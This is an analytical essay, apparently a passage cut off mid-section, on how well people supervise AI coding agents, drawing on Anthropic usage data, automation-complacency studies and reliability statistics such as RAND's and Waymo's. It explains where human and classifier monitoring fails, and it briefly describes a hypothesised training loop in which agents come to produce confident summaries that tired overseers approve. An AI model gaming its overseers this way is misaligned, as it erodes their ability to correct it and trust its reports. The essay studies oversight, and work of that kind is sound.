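Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. The gradual rise suggested to Anthropic that trust builds steadily.

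Interruptions also rose with experience. In Anthropic's data, users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn starts when Claude begins to work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Anthropic attributes both trends to a change in how users supervise. Someone who approves every action can reject a bad one when asked and seldom needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to interrupt to stop it.

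In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Smaller groups of users already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about what they needed.

Most turns are short, and the median hardly changed from about 45 seconds over the period, but the longest turns grew much longer. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled. The growth was smooth across model releases, whereas better models alone should have produced jumps. Anthropic therefore suspects that heavy users were also growing more trusting and more ambitious, and that the product was improving. We can learn about heavy users from these longest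 turns, but very little about the typical operator.

Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This is compatible with the rise in interruptions, because the staff figures cover one company over months in which the agent improved, while the interruption figures compare users with different amounts of experience. One would hope to see fewer interventions and better results if growing trust were justified. However, Claude judged whether each task had succeeded, so a task with a fault that neither the employee nor Claude noticed would count as a success.

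Anthropic also looked at agents that its customers build on its models. People had some involvement in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the classifier sometimes labeled actions as involving a person when they didn't.

The study has several limits, most of which Anthropic points out. It covers only one product, Claude Code, which people use mainly for software, and software is unusually easy to test before release. Everyone started on manual approval by default, so some users may have changed the setting out of preference rather than because they trusted the agent more. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more interruptions.

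Another problem is that people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from the rest at the outset. The experience curves cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, five months before the study appeared, so anyone who got that far had averaged about five sessions a day. Suppose 1,000 people sign up, of whom 200 always use auto-approval and 800 never do. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second reach 750 sessions, 60 of the remaining 140 use auto-approval. The share has risen from 20% to 43% without anyone changing how they work.

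### Two readings of the interruption rate

If most of the change is real, operators may be moving from approval to competent monitoring, having learnt where the agent tends to go wrong. They would then stop reading harmless commands and save their attention for moments that need it. Alternatively, they may be checking less, noticing less and interrupting only when the trouble is obvious. Anthropic leans towards the first explanation, and takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of "some form of active monitoring".

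The interruption rate alone cannot settle this, because it counts the times users stepped in and leaves out the times they should have. Here are two invented operators who both interrupt 9% of turns:

| Operator | Turns that go wrong, per 100 | Share of those the operator notices | Turns interrupted | Faulty turns missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 10 | 90% | 9 | 1 |
| George | 30 | 30% | 9 | 21 |

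An operator who took on harder work while paying less attention could move from Farah's row to George's with no change in her interruption rate. The table also assumes that every interruption responds to a mistake, but the list above gives other reasons for interrupting.

Longer turns also complicate the comparison. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that a prompt from a novice at the task led to about five actions, and a prompt from an expert to about twelve. If new and long-standing users in the February study differed in the same way, newcomers would interrupt once per 100 actions and veterans once per 133. Veterans would then interrupt a larger share of turns but interrupt less often per action. This is only suggestive, since someone can be an expert at the task and new to the tool.

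To test whether operators become competent monitors or notice less as they gain experience, researchers could independently check a random sample of turns for errors, including turns that nobody interrupted. They would follow the same people for months, on tasks of similar difficulty and preferably with the same model, and measure the share of faulty turns each person stopped. If operators become competent monitors, that share should hold steady or rise, and they should interrupt soon after the error. If they are noticing less, the share should fall, and they should discover more of their problems after the turn has ended. Researchers would also have to count refusals at the permission prompt as interventions, or newcomers would look more passive than they are.

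Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest some easier measures. An employer can plant known errors in an agent's work and record who catches them. It can also check whether people spend less time on each review as they gain experience while approving just as much. Shorter reviews may reflect either practice or less careful checking, but a missed planted error is fairly direct evidence of poor checking. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could also use the data for other purposes, such as performance reviews.

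### What operators catch

Anthropic later commissioned a test similar to the planted-error one. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a research vendor ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers in an artificial environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through the session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

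The testers had no codebase of their own at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than someone at work. Anthropic was also making a case for its product, as it was about to replace most permission prompts with a classifier, a separate automated check that lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. The classifier caught 89% of the same commands. The drop from 17% to 5% also happened within single sessions, so it points to habit or tiredness and cannot show the effect of months of experience. Still, the testers were answering every prompt, so a simple count of approvals and refusals would have made them look like closely involved supervisors.

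Players of an informal online game did far better at judging agents' commands. They caught about two threats in three over some 40,000 plays, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the commands differed from those in the vendor's study, some were ambiguous without knowledge of the computer they would run on, and the players had chosen to play. But the players only had to spot threats, whereas the testers were trying to complete a coding task.

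Anthropic found that people approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use. That rate alone proves little, because most commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Someone who approved everything automatically would accept the plans too, so at least some users seem to save their attention for larger decisions, though some rejections may just mean that the user had a different idea. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

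Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have used the classifier by default instead of manual approval, unless the user or an administrator had already chosen otherwise. Anthropic staff had told the programmer Simon Willison that almost everyone at the company already worked this way. New users therefore start with roughly the level of supervision that experienced users used to adopt over time, and later data from Claude Code will no longer show the same gradual move away from manual approval. New users may also miss a chance to learn how the agent behaves by reading its commands, although Anthropic's results suggest that many people who approved commands were hardly reading them.

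*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found no sign that those who gave agents more autonomy made up for it with closer attention or stronger safeguards elsewhere. Such compensation would be expected if people were replacing approval with better monitoring. The survey compared autonomy in 11 activities, such as testing and planning, with how often developers approved seven types of action without close review. More autonomy went with more unexamined approvals in 48 of the 77 pairs, but it was not associated with the use of safeguards in any of 110 comparisons.

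Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving the agent's actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who knew of none (70% against 43%), even after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long they had used agents. The survey relies on self-reports and compares different developers at one point in time. Developers who approve prompts without a close look may still be watching the output, as 57% said they did. The results are evidence against the idea that operators automatically compensate, but they do not show how many errors anyone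 missed.

The best evidence against complacency comes from records of developers' work before and after their projects adopted agents. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers across 103 software projects. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers whose projects had no agent activity. Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development, and found small improvements in testing among the developers who worked with agents. The comparison group may have used AI in ways that left no trace in the projects, which would hide part of any effect.

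Subject knowledge also seems to help users when something has visibly gone wrong. Among sessions that ran into trouble, Anthropic found verified success in 15% of those with apparent experts and 4% of those with apparent novices. Novices gave up in 19% of such sessions, compared with 5–7% for other users. This is consistent with competent monitoring, but the evidence is partly circular because Claude rated expertise from the session itself, partly by what the user asked it to verify and by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user.

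When agents do enough work, operators have to check less of it, however much they trust them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. An employee who did nothing but supervise would have ten minutes for each hour of an agent's work. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools that make the agents' work easier to see and by monitoring whole pipelines. Supervision in such a workplace is best judged by whether people spend their limited attention on the right things.

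### Complacency in the laboratory

Aviation researchers studied the same problem with simpler machines. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people work at a simplified flight simulation, where they steered to keep a target centred, managed the fuel, and monitored an automated system meant to detect and correct engine faults. The automation missed some faults, and the participants had to catch those themselves. The automation's reliability stayed constant for half of the participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for the rest.

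After about 20 minutes, people with the constant automation caught roughly a third of its failures, against about four-fifths among people whose automation kept changing in reliability. When participants had only the engine system to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. They monitored badly only when steady automation gave them little reason to keep looking and other work competed for their attention. Most people who supervise agents work under those conditions. This effect may also account for part of the gap between the vendor's testers and the players of the online game.

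A low detection rate does not prove that the participants were careless. Someone doing three tasks at once has to neglect something, and it is sensible to check the part that usually works less often. To criticize the participants as complacent, one would have to show that they checked less often than the consequences of a miss justified. An operator supervising an agent faces the same trade-off, usually with a poorer idea of the failure rate.

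One remedy is to hand the work back to the person now and then, which engineers call adaptive automation. *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, describes it as a way to keep the benefits of automation while reducing its drawbacks. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested it with the same three tasks over three half-hour sessions. Every group caught few failures during the first 40 minutes of automation. In the middle of the second session, some participants did the engine task by hand for ten minutes. After they returned it to automation, they caught significantly more failures than before. This happened whether the experimenters gave manual control to everyone in a group or only to people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard.

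Ten minutes is too short to rebuild a lost skill, so the manual period probably restored attention or a sense of how the gauges normally behave. A developer might benefit similarly from occasionally writing a migration herself, but this experiment doesn't show how often she would need to do so or how long the benefit would last.

Experience with automation does not seem to prevent complacency. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in both experts and beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. This is compatible with Claude Code's expert users recovering better from problems, because they knew what to do once a problem appeared, whereas a complacent operator fails to notice the problem.

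### Bainbridge on monitoring and lost skill

Ten years before the flight-simulation experiments, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mostly about industrial plants, explained why this arrangement is difficult for people. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks", whether or not people do them well. The operator then has to monitor the automatic system and take over or call for help when it fails.

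Taking over requires skills that fade without use. The operator takes over when the process is already behaving strangely, so she needs more skill than on an ordinary day. She may also know too little about the current state of the plant to decide quickly, because she has not been controlling it. Bainbridge added that the first generation of supervisors relied on what they had learnt from controlling the process by hand, and that their successors would not have that knowledge.

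Even a motivated person loses concentration after about half an hour of monitoring a system where very little happens. An alarm can help, but somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. And if the company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, she cannot check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Much of this also applies to coding agents. A developer who has not written a migration for two years will find it harder to spot a bad one, and a beginner who has always had an agent may never learn how. But unlike a plant operator, who has to think while the plant keeps running, a developer can often stop an agent, reread its changes and run tests before anything goes live. The loss of skill is therefore most dangerous where an agent acts directly on live systems or produces too much work to reread.

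Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible. She also noted that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators so rarely get real practice.

### Do agents erode the abilities that oversight needs?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and go further. In their view, present ways of building and deploying agents damage the human oversight that is supposed to make them safe. Their case rests on five premises:

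1. Agents can take costly or irreversible wrong actions. Neither testing beforehand nor reading the output afterwards catches these reliably, so a person has to judge the agent's actions while it runs.
2. To do this, the person needs knowledge of the subject, sustained attention and an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing.
3. Current products do little to support any of these. They produce more material than anyone can read and ask for approval in pieces, from someone who is also trying to get her own work done.
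4. Long use of automation weakens the attention, critical thinking and skill that the job requires.
5. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train their systems on them, agents may come to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

The first premise, that the other checks sometimes fail, is correct. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment missed most of the planted defects even with the finished code in front of them. It does not follow that a person has to supervise in real time, and the classifier that caught 89% of the dangerous commands is an obvious alternative. Mitchell and colleagues accept automated checks for properties that require no judgement. The disagreement is therefore about how much of the work requires judgement, and recognising a clearly dangerous command requires little.

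The second and third premises have good support. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, respondents found supervision tiring even though most said agents reduced their workload. Sixty-three percent rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which has the least direct evidence. Mitchell and colleagues cite reports of deskilling, studies in which people relied too much on chatbots, and early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Most of this evidence concerns people who let an AI do a task for them. It does not track how the ability to catch errors changes in people who supervise agents. The premise also combines two kinds of loss. Attention can lapse within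 half an hour and recover after ten minutes of manual work, while skill fades over months or years and takes longer to recover. A direct test would measure how many errors the same people catch before and after several months of supervising agents, and compare them with similar people who had not supervised agents. Awan's study had a comparison group of this kind and found no extra decline in reviewing, but it measured reviewers' behavior rather than their ability.

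Mitchell and colleagues call the training loop in the fifth premise "potential", and it depends on how much human approval counts in training. They say developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, and argue that this makes human feedback an even less dependable corrective. But it also weakens the loop, because a tired overseer's approval then has less influence on the next model.

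Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Anthropic's usage data show that operators do change how they supervise, but it is an open question whether they catch as much as before. Another objection is that better logs and explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but reply that reading them takes attention and skill that are already in short supply, and that a wrong explanation can increase trust that was already too high.

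The last objection is that better alignment, meaning AI that more reliably does what people intend, will make oversight unnecessary. The reply is that nobody has shown this, and that training on human preferences passes on the raters' own weaknesses. This is fair for agents in use now. But if failures became much rarer, people would be at their worst at oversight, and the reply leaves open how much of it would still be worthwhile.

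Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers write down their own view before seeing the agent's, review related actions in one batch, and regularly do some of the work without AI. They also recommend that employers rotate people between tasks and avoid assigning oversight to anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved. Even if agents cause no lasting loss of skill, the flight-simulation results are reason enough to try some of these measures. Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike systems that slow them down in this way.

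### How reduced checking distorts the record

Whichever reading is right, an operator who checks less also sees fewer of the agent's failures. The failure rate she observes is a product of three numbers:

observed failure rate = true failure rate × share of tasks checked × share of failures caught on checking

Suppose an agent fails on 2% of tasks, and its operator checks a random 20% of tasks and catches 80% of the failures among them. Over 1,000 tasks, the agent fails about 20 times. About four of those failures are among the 200 tasks she checks, and she catches about three. If she assumes that every other task went well, she will estimate a failure rate of about 0.3%, less than a sixth of the true rate.

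The table follows her as she relaxes. The agent stays the same throughout, with 20 failures per 1,000 tasks.

| Stage | Tasks checked | Failures caught on checking | Failures seen per 1,000 tasks | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First weeks | 100% | 80% | 16 | 1.6% |
| Growing trust | 50% | 80% | 8 | 0.8% |
| Settled routine | 20% | 80% | 3.2 | 0.32% |
| Routine with hasty checks | 20% | 40% | 1.6 | 0.16% |

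The agent's record appears to improve tenfold between the first row and the last. She may take this as a reason to check even less, which continues the loop between trust and use. The distortion can also hide a real decline. Suppose an update raises the true failure rate from 2% to 5% just as she cuts her checks from half of the tasks to a tenth. The agent now fails two and a half times as often, but the failures she sees drop from eight per 1,000 tasks to four.

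She can correct much of this by dividing the failures she finds by the tasks she checked. In the settled routine, she finds 3.2 failures in 200 checked tasks, or 1.6%, and dividing that by the 80% of failures she catches gives the true rate of 2%. The correction works only if she picks tasks at random and has some idea of her catch rate, which she could estimate from planted errors. Her estimate will probably be too high if she mainly checks work that looks suspicious, and it may be too low if she checks whatever is quick to check. She also needs to know which tasks she checked and what the agent did in them, but only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey log or audit their agents' actions.

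Some failures become obvious without any check, as when a live database disappears. If she later learned of a quarter of the failures she missed in this way, she would know of about 7.4 failures per 1,000 tasks in the settled routine instead of 3.2. Her count would be more accurate, but it would overrepresent failures that are hard to overlook. She would still not know about most of the less noticeable ones, such as a wrong figure in a report that nobody recalculates.

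## How much a clean record proves

Suppose an operator avoids these distortions. She checks every task, her checks catch every failure, and after 750 tasks she has found none. Her clean record is accurate, but the agent could still have a failure rate that she might not accept.

### The failure-free bound

If an agent has a chance *p* of failing each task and the tasks are independent, its chance of completing *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure, so a clean record of 100 tasks is weak evidence against a 1% failure rate. A clean record of 300 tasks is fairly strong evidence, because the same agent would have only a 5% chance of achieving it.

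Engineers turn this into a confidence level by subtracting the chance of the clean run from one:

C = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At 95% confidence, (1 − *p*)ⁿ equals 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. So *n* × *p* is about 3, which gives a shortcut:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 750 clean tasks, the operator can claim a failure rate below 3/750, or 0.4%.

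| Clean tasks | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 750 | 0.4% (1 in 250) |
| 3,000 | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

In other words, the shortcut requires the operator to wait until an agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would have failed three times on average.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that "confidence" here means there would be at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures if the true rate were above the bound. It does not mean a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, because that probability also depends on what the operator believed beforehand. The agent may also be far better than the bound, but the record hardly helps to show how much better. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks gets through 750 without a failure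 47% of the time, and one that fails once in a million almost always does.

Whether 0.4% is good enough depends on the failure. It may be fine for a badly written test, but few people would accept a 1 in 250 chance of losing a live database. If the operator would tolerate one destructive error in 10,000 tasks, she would need about 30,000 clean tasks to show that her agent meets this standard. At 100 tasks a day, that would take 300 working days.

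Incomplete checking weakens the bound. If she checked a random 20% of the 750 tasks and would have caught 80% of the failures in that sample, her record provides only as much evidence as about 120 fully checked tasks, and the bound rises to 2.5%. A single failure also raises the bound, to about 0.63% if all 750 tasks were fully checked.

### Miles without a fatality

Self-driving cars are the best-known application of this arithmetic. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that they matched that rate, autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would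 take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That is the minimum, since it assumes a perfect run. To estimate a rate, researchers need failures to count. With *x* failures, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96/√*x* of the estimate, so a margin of 20% requires 96 fatalities. At the human rate, those would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. The distances are much shorter for less serious outcomes because they happen more often:

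| Aim, at 95% confidence | Fatalities (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement on human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

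As cars approach human performance, the difference becomes harder to detect. If the cars reduced fatalities by only 5%, the test in the last row would require 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before releasing the cars by test driving alone, and would need other methods such as simulation and scenario testing.

### What Waymo's mileage supports

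The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It estimates that it had 82% fewer crashes with injuries, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

Waymo's injury claim is strong. Its percentages imply about 180 injury crashes, compared with more than 1,000 for human drivers, and a count of 180 has a margin of error of about 15%. The count of serious crashes is only about three, but human drivers would have had 58, and that difference is large enough to support a claim of a large reduction. Chance could produce a count of three even if the long-run average were nearly nine, which would still be about 85% below the human figure.

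The comparison covers only surface streets, not freeways, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have cited the cars' use of pre-mapped urban roads as another limitation. Police records also miss many human crashes. Waymo corrects for this in its injury figures but not in its figures for serious crashes, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles that also found fewer crashes for Waymo, with 1.28 per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

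The fatality claim is much weaker. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the human fatality rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. At those rates, the failure-free distance is between 214 and 272 million miles, so Waymo has driven roughly far enough. But that distance is enough only if nobody died, and Waymo's headline comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads. At the human rate, we would expect only three or four deaths over Waymo's mileage, which is too few to usefully estimate a rate that may be even lower.

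Waymo's results for individual cities show how much clean records can differ in value. It had no serious-injury or fatal crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, so all three show a 100% reduction:

| City | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
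| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The Los Angeles record is strong evidence that Waymo is safer than human drivers there. The Austin record barely supports the same claim for that city. The Atlanta record is compatible with a crash rate more than 50% above the human rate, and drivers no better than average would have about a 15% chance of a record this good. Waymo's results in other cities make a rate that high unlikely, but only if driving in Atlanta is similar.

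### Approval in advance and judgement in retrospect

Kalra and Paddock's 400-year figure assumes a fleet of 100 cars, which looks small given Waymo's mileage. Derek Jones, who writes about evidence in software engineering, objected to that assumption on a system-safety mailing list in December 2025 and called the figure "just silly". He argued that a fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for one hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

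Waymo's growth supports his point about speed. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts its total at 170.7 million miles at the end of December 2025, so the company added about 100 million in the next six months. At that pace, it would reach 8.8 billion miles in about 42 years. If the total kept growing by 59% every six months, it would get there in less than four years.

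Strigini (2025), replying on the same list in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, wrote that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation in the first place, which is a different problem from judging a car that has already operated on a large scale. For example, regulators can see from the statistics that most large airliners have had low accident rates. It is harder to tell, when certifying a new type, whether it will do as well or will be one of the rare types that kill many passengers before engineers fix the design.

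As Jones says, a large fleet can produce the evidence, but only once it is on the road, so passengers and other road users bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. That may still be worthwhile. Strigini mentions another RAND report that argued for adopting autonomous cars quickly to make roads safer sooner, which he says raises ethical questions about transferring risk between present and future users. Waymo describes its crash data as "retrospective validation" and uses other methods to assess whether its system is ready.

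Evidence about AI agents can accumulate even faster. If a million people each give an agent one task a day, it completes 30,000 tasks in about 45 minutes. But if it makes one destructive error in 10,000 tasks, it will have made about three by then, and the vendor will know only if the people affected notice and report them. An operator still has to decide in advance whether to give a new agent access to a live database. The vendor's record helps her if it covers the same version of the agent doing similar work.

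### An even chance of another clean run

The bound limits the failure rate but does not forecast how the next batch of tasks will go. The Beta updating described earlier can provide a forecast. With a uniform prior, an operator who has seen *n* clean tasks expects the next to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If it does, the probability for the task after that is (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3), and so on. When she multiplies these together, all the middle terms cancel, and the chance that the next *m* tasks are all clean is:

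(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

After *n* clean tasks, the chance that the next *n* will all succeed is very close to a half. After 50 clean tasks, the operator should be 98.1% sure that the next one will succeed but only 50.5% sure that the next 50 all will. After 750, the chance that every task succeeds is 91% for the next 75, 50% for the next 750 and 9% for the next 7,500.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) derived the same result for hours of operation in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an assessor knows nothing about a program beforehand and then sees it run for *t* hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failure is even. Critical systems on civil airliners had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. On test results alone, an assessor would have to watch one machine run without failure for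 a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years, to give it an even chance of lasting another billion.

Software failures come from design faults that may stay hidden for a very long time. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults caused errors only about once every 5,000 years of running. A test is unlikely to trigger any particular fault of this kind, but a system that has many of them and runs on many machines will fail now and then.

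Littlewood and Strigini admit that assuming complete ignorance is rather unrealistic. An operator who has used similar agents, or has read a careful evaluation of this one, may reasonably start with more optimism than a uniform prior implies. Her forecast will then be better than even, but part of her confidence will come from that earlier knowledge.

### Why confidence beforehand matters

Suppose, for simplicity, that an agent is either good, failing once in 100,000 tasks on average, or mediocre, failing once in 1,000. A good agent has a 99% chance of completing 750 tasks without a failure, and a mediocre one has a 47% chance. A clean record is therefore about 2.1 times as likely with a good agent, so it multiplies the odds that the agent is good by about 2.1.

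| Belief that the agent is good, beforehand | After 750 clean tasks | After 7,500 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 68% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Three operators who start with different beliefs about an agent and see the same clean record will still disagree after 750 tasks about as much as they did at the start, even though all of them have reasoned correctly. By 7,500 tasks they agree, because a mediocre agent would almost certainly have failed by then. Prior belief matters most when the record is short compared with the interval between failures, which is nearly always the case for the rarest and most serious failures.

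Littlewood and Strigini give a more extreme example, in which a system is supposed to have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but the assessor can test it for only 1,000. To be 50% sure after a clean test that the system would last a million hours, one of their assessors has to be 45.8% sure beforehand, so the test adds about four percentage points.

Strong prior confidence therefore needs its own evidence. One source is the developer's history, but Littlewood and Strigini show that this is limited too. If an operator starts from ignorance, the rule for the next task also applies to the next product of a development method. If a vendor's last four models all met some standard, the chance that the next one will is five in six. Even this assumes that the new model is comparable to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how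 similar two pieces of software are.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few operators could describe their full prior distribution for an agent's failure rate. If they choose a mathematically convenient distribution instead, it can add optimism that they have no evidence for. When the record contains few or no failures, that optimism remains in the conclusion.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The assessor states only what she can defend, such as being 90% sure that the system meets its engineering target. Many different priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that leaves her with the least confidence after the test. For a clean record, this worst case has two parts. If the system meets the target, it only just meets it. If it misses the target, its failure rate is just above the limit she wants to rule out, where a clean run is as likely as it can be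 for a system that is not safe enough. Her confidence that the rate is within the limit is then at least:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Here θ is her confidence beforehand, ε is the target and *p* is the limit. Zhao and colleagues apply this to Kalra and Paddock's problem, where the limit is the human fatality rate and the company's target is 100 times lower. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the car meets this target needs 69 million fatality-free miles to reach 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If she is only 10% sure, she needs 476 million, and Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million lies between the two.

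The same formula works for an agent. Suppose the limit is one failure in 10,000 tasks and the target is one in a million. An operator who is 90% sure beforehand that the agent meets the target needs about 7,500 clean tasks, and one who is 10% sure needs about 52,000. The standard bound gives 30,000 clean tasks.

The saving depends entirely on whether the 90% is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from separate safety systems, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop, that are simple enough to verify by conventional methods. For an agent, the equivalent might be a rule outside the model that blocks it from deleting live data. General optimism about a vendor would not justify the figure. The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the target, however long the clean record, because the assessor has stated no belief about performance better than the target.

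One failure can greatly increase the mileage an assessor needs. For a stricter limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, the assessor who is 90% sure needs about 186 million fatality-free miles under the formula. Zhao and colleagues find that she needs 3.9 billion miles if the record includes one death. In the worst case, a car that met its target would almost never have killed anyone, so the death is strong evidence that the car missed its target.

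### The assumption that nothing changes

All these calculations assume that the tasks are drawn independently from a fixed mix and that the agent does not change. Strigini accepts that such assumptions are normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that the evidence cannot support even under ideal conditions is certainly too optimistic.

Independence may be the first assumption to fail. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes several reasons why software failures cluster. Difficult inputs tend to arrive together, one failure can corrupt a program's internal state and cause others, and conditions can become increasingly stressful. An agent that misunderstands a project early in a session may make related mistakes for the rest of it. Suppose 750 tasks come from 15 sessions of 50, and each session goes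 either entirely well or badly. A clean record then gives the operator only 15 independent observations, which support the claim that fewer than about 18% of sessions go badly, but no stronger claim.

Salako and Zhao also find that if an assessor doubts that task outcomes are independent and starts with too little confidence in the system, a growing clean record can eventually lower that confidence. A reliable agent with a small, independent chance of failure on each task should eventually fail. A very long clean run may therefore suggest that conditions have stayed easy, when even an unreliable agent could do well. This is a worst-case result, and few operators will have records long enough for it to matter, but it shows that more clean tasks of the same kind are not always better evidence.

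The bound also depends on the mixture of tasks. Suppose the 750 clean tasks were 700 software tests and 50 database migrations. The bound of 0.4% applies to that mixture, but for migrations alone, the 50 clean tasks give a bound of 5.8%. If the operator moves the agent to migrations full time, most of her record becomes much less relevant, although the agent is the same. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about operating systems, whose reliability differed greatly from one site to another.

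Some safety records hold up when the setting changes. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes a statement that safety held up although the operating environment had "changed substantially". By then, Waymo had added airport service and driven enough miles in Atlanta for statistically significant results. The evidence is good where crashes are common. In Atlanta, Waymo had 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 5.4 million miles. But the company learnt this by driving there, so the result does not show that the earlier record would have been enough on its own.

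### Carrying a record over to a new model, tool or task

Agents change more often than airliners, and an operator who gets a new model has to decide what her old record is worth. She might count all of it, on the grounds that the new model is supposed to be better, or start again from zero. Zhao and colleagues calculate what lies between these extremes. In their example, an old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, enough for the assessor who was 90% sure of it beforehand. The further fatality-free miles that the new version needs depend on how sure she is that it is no worse:

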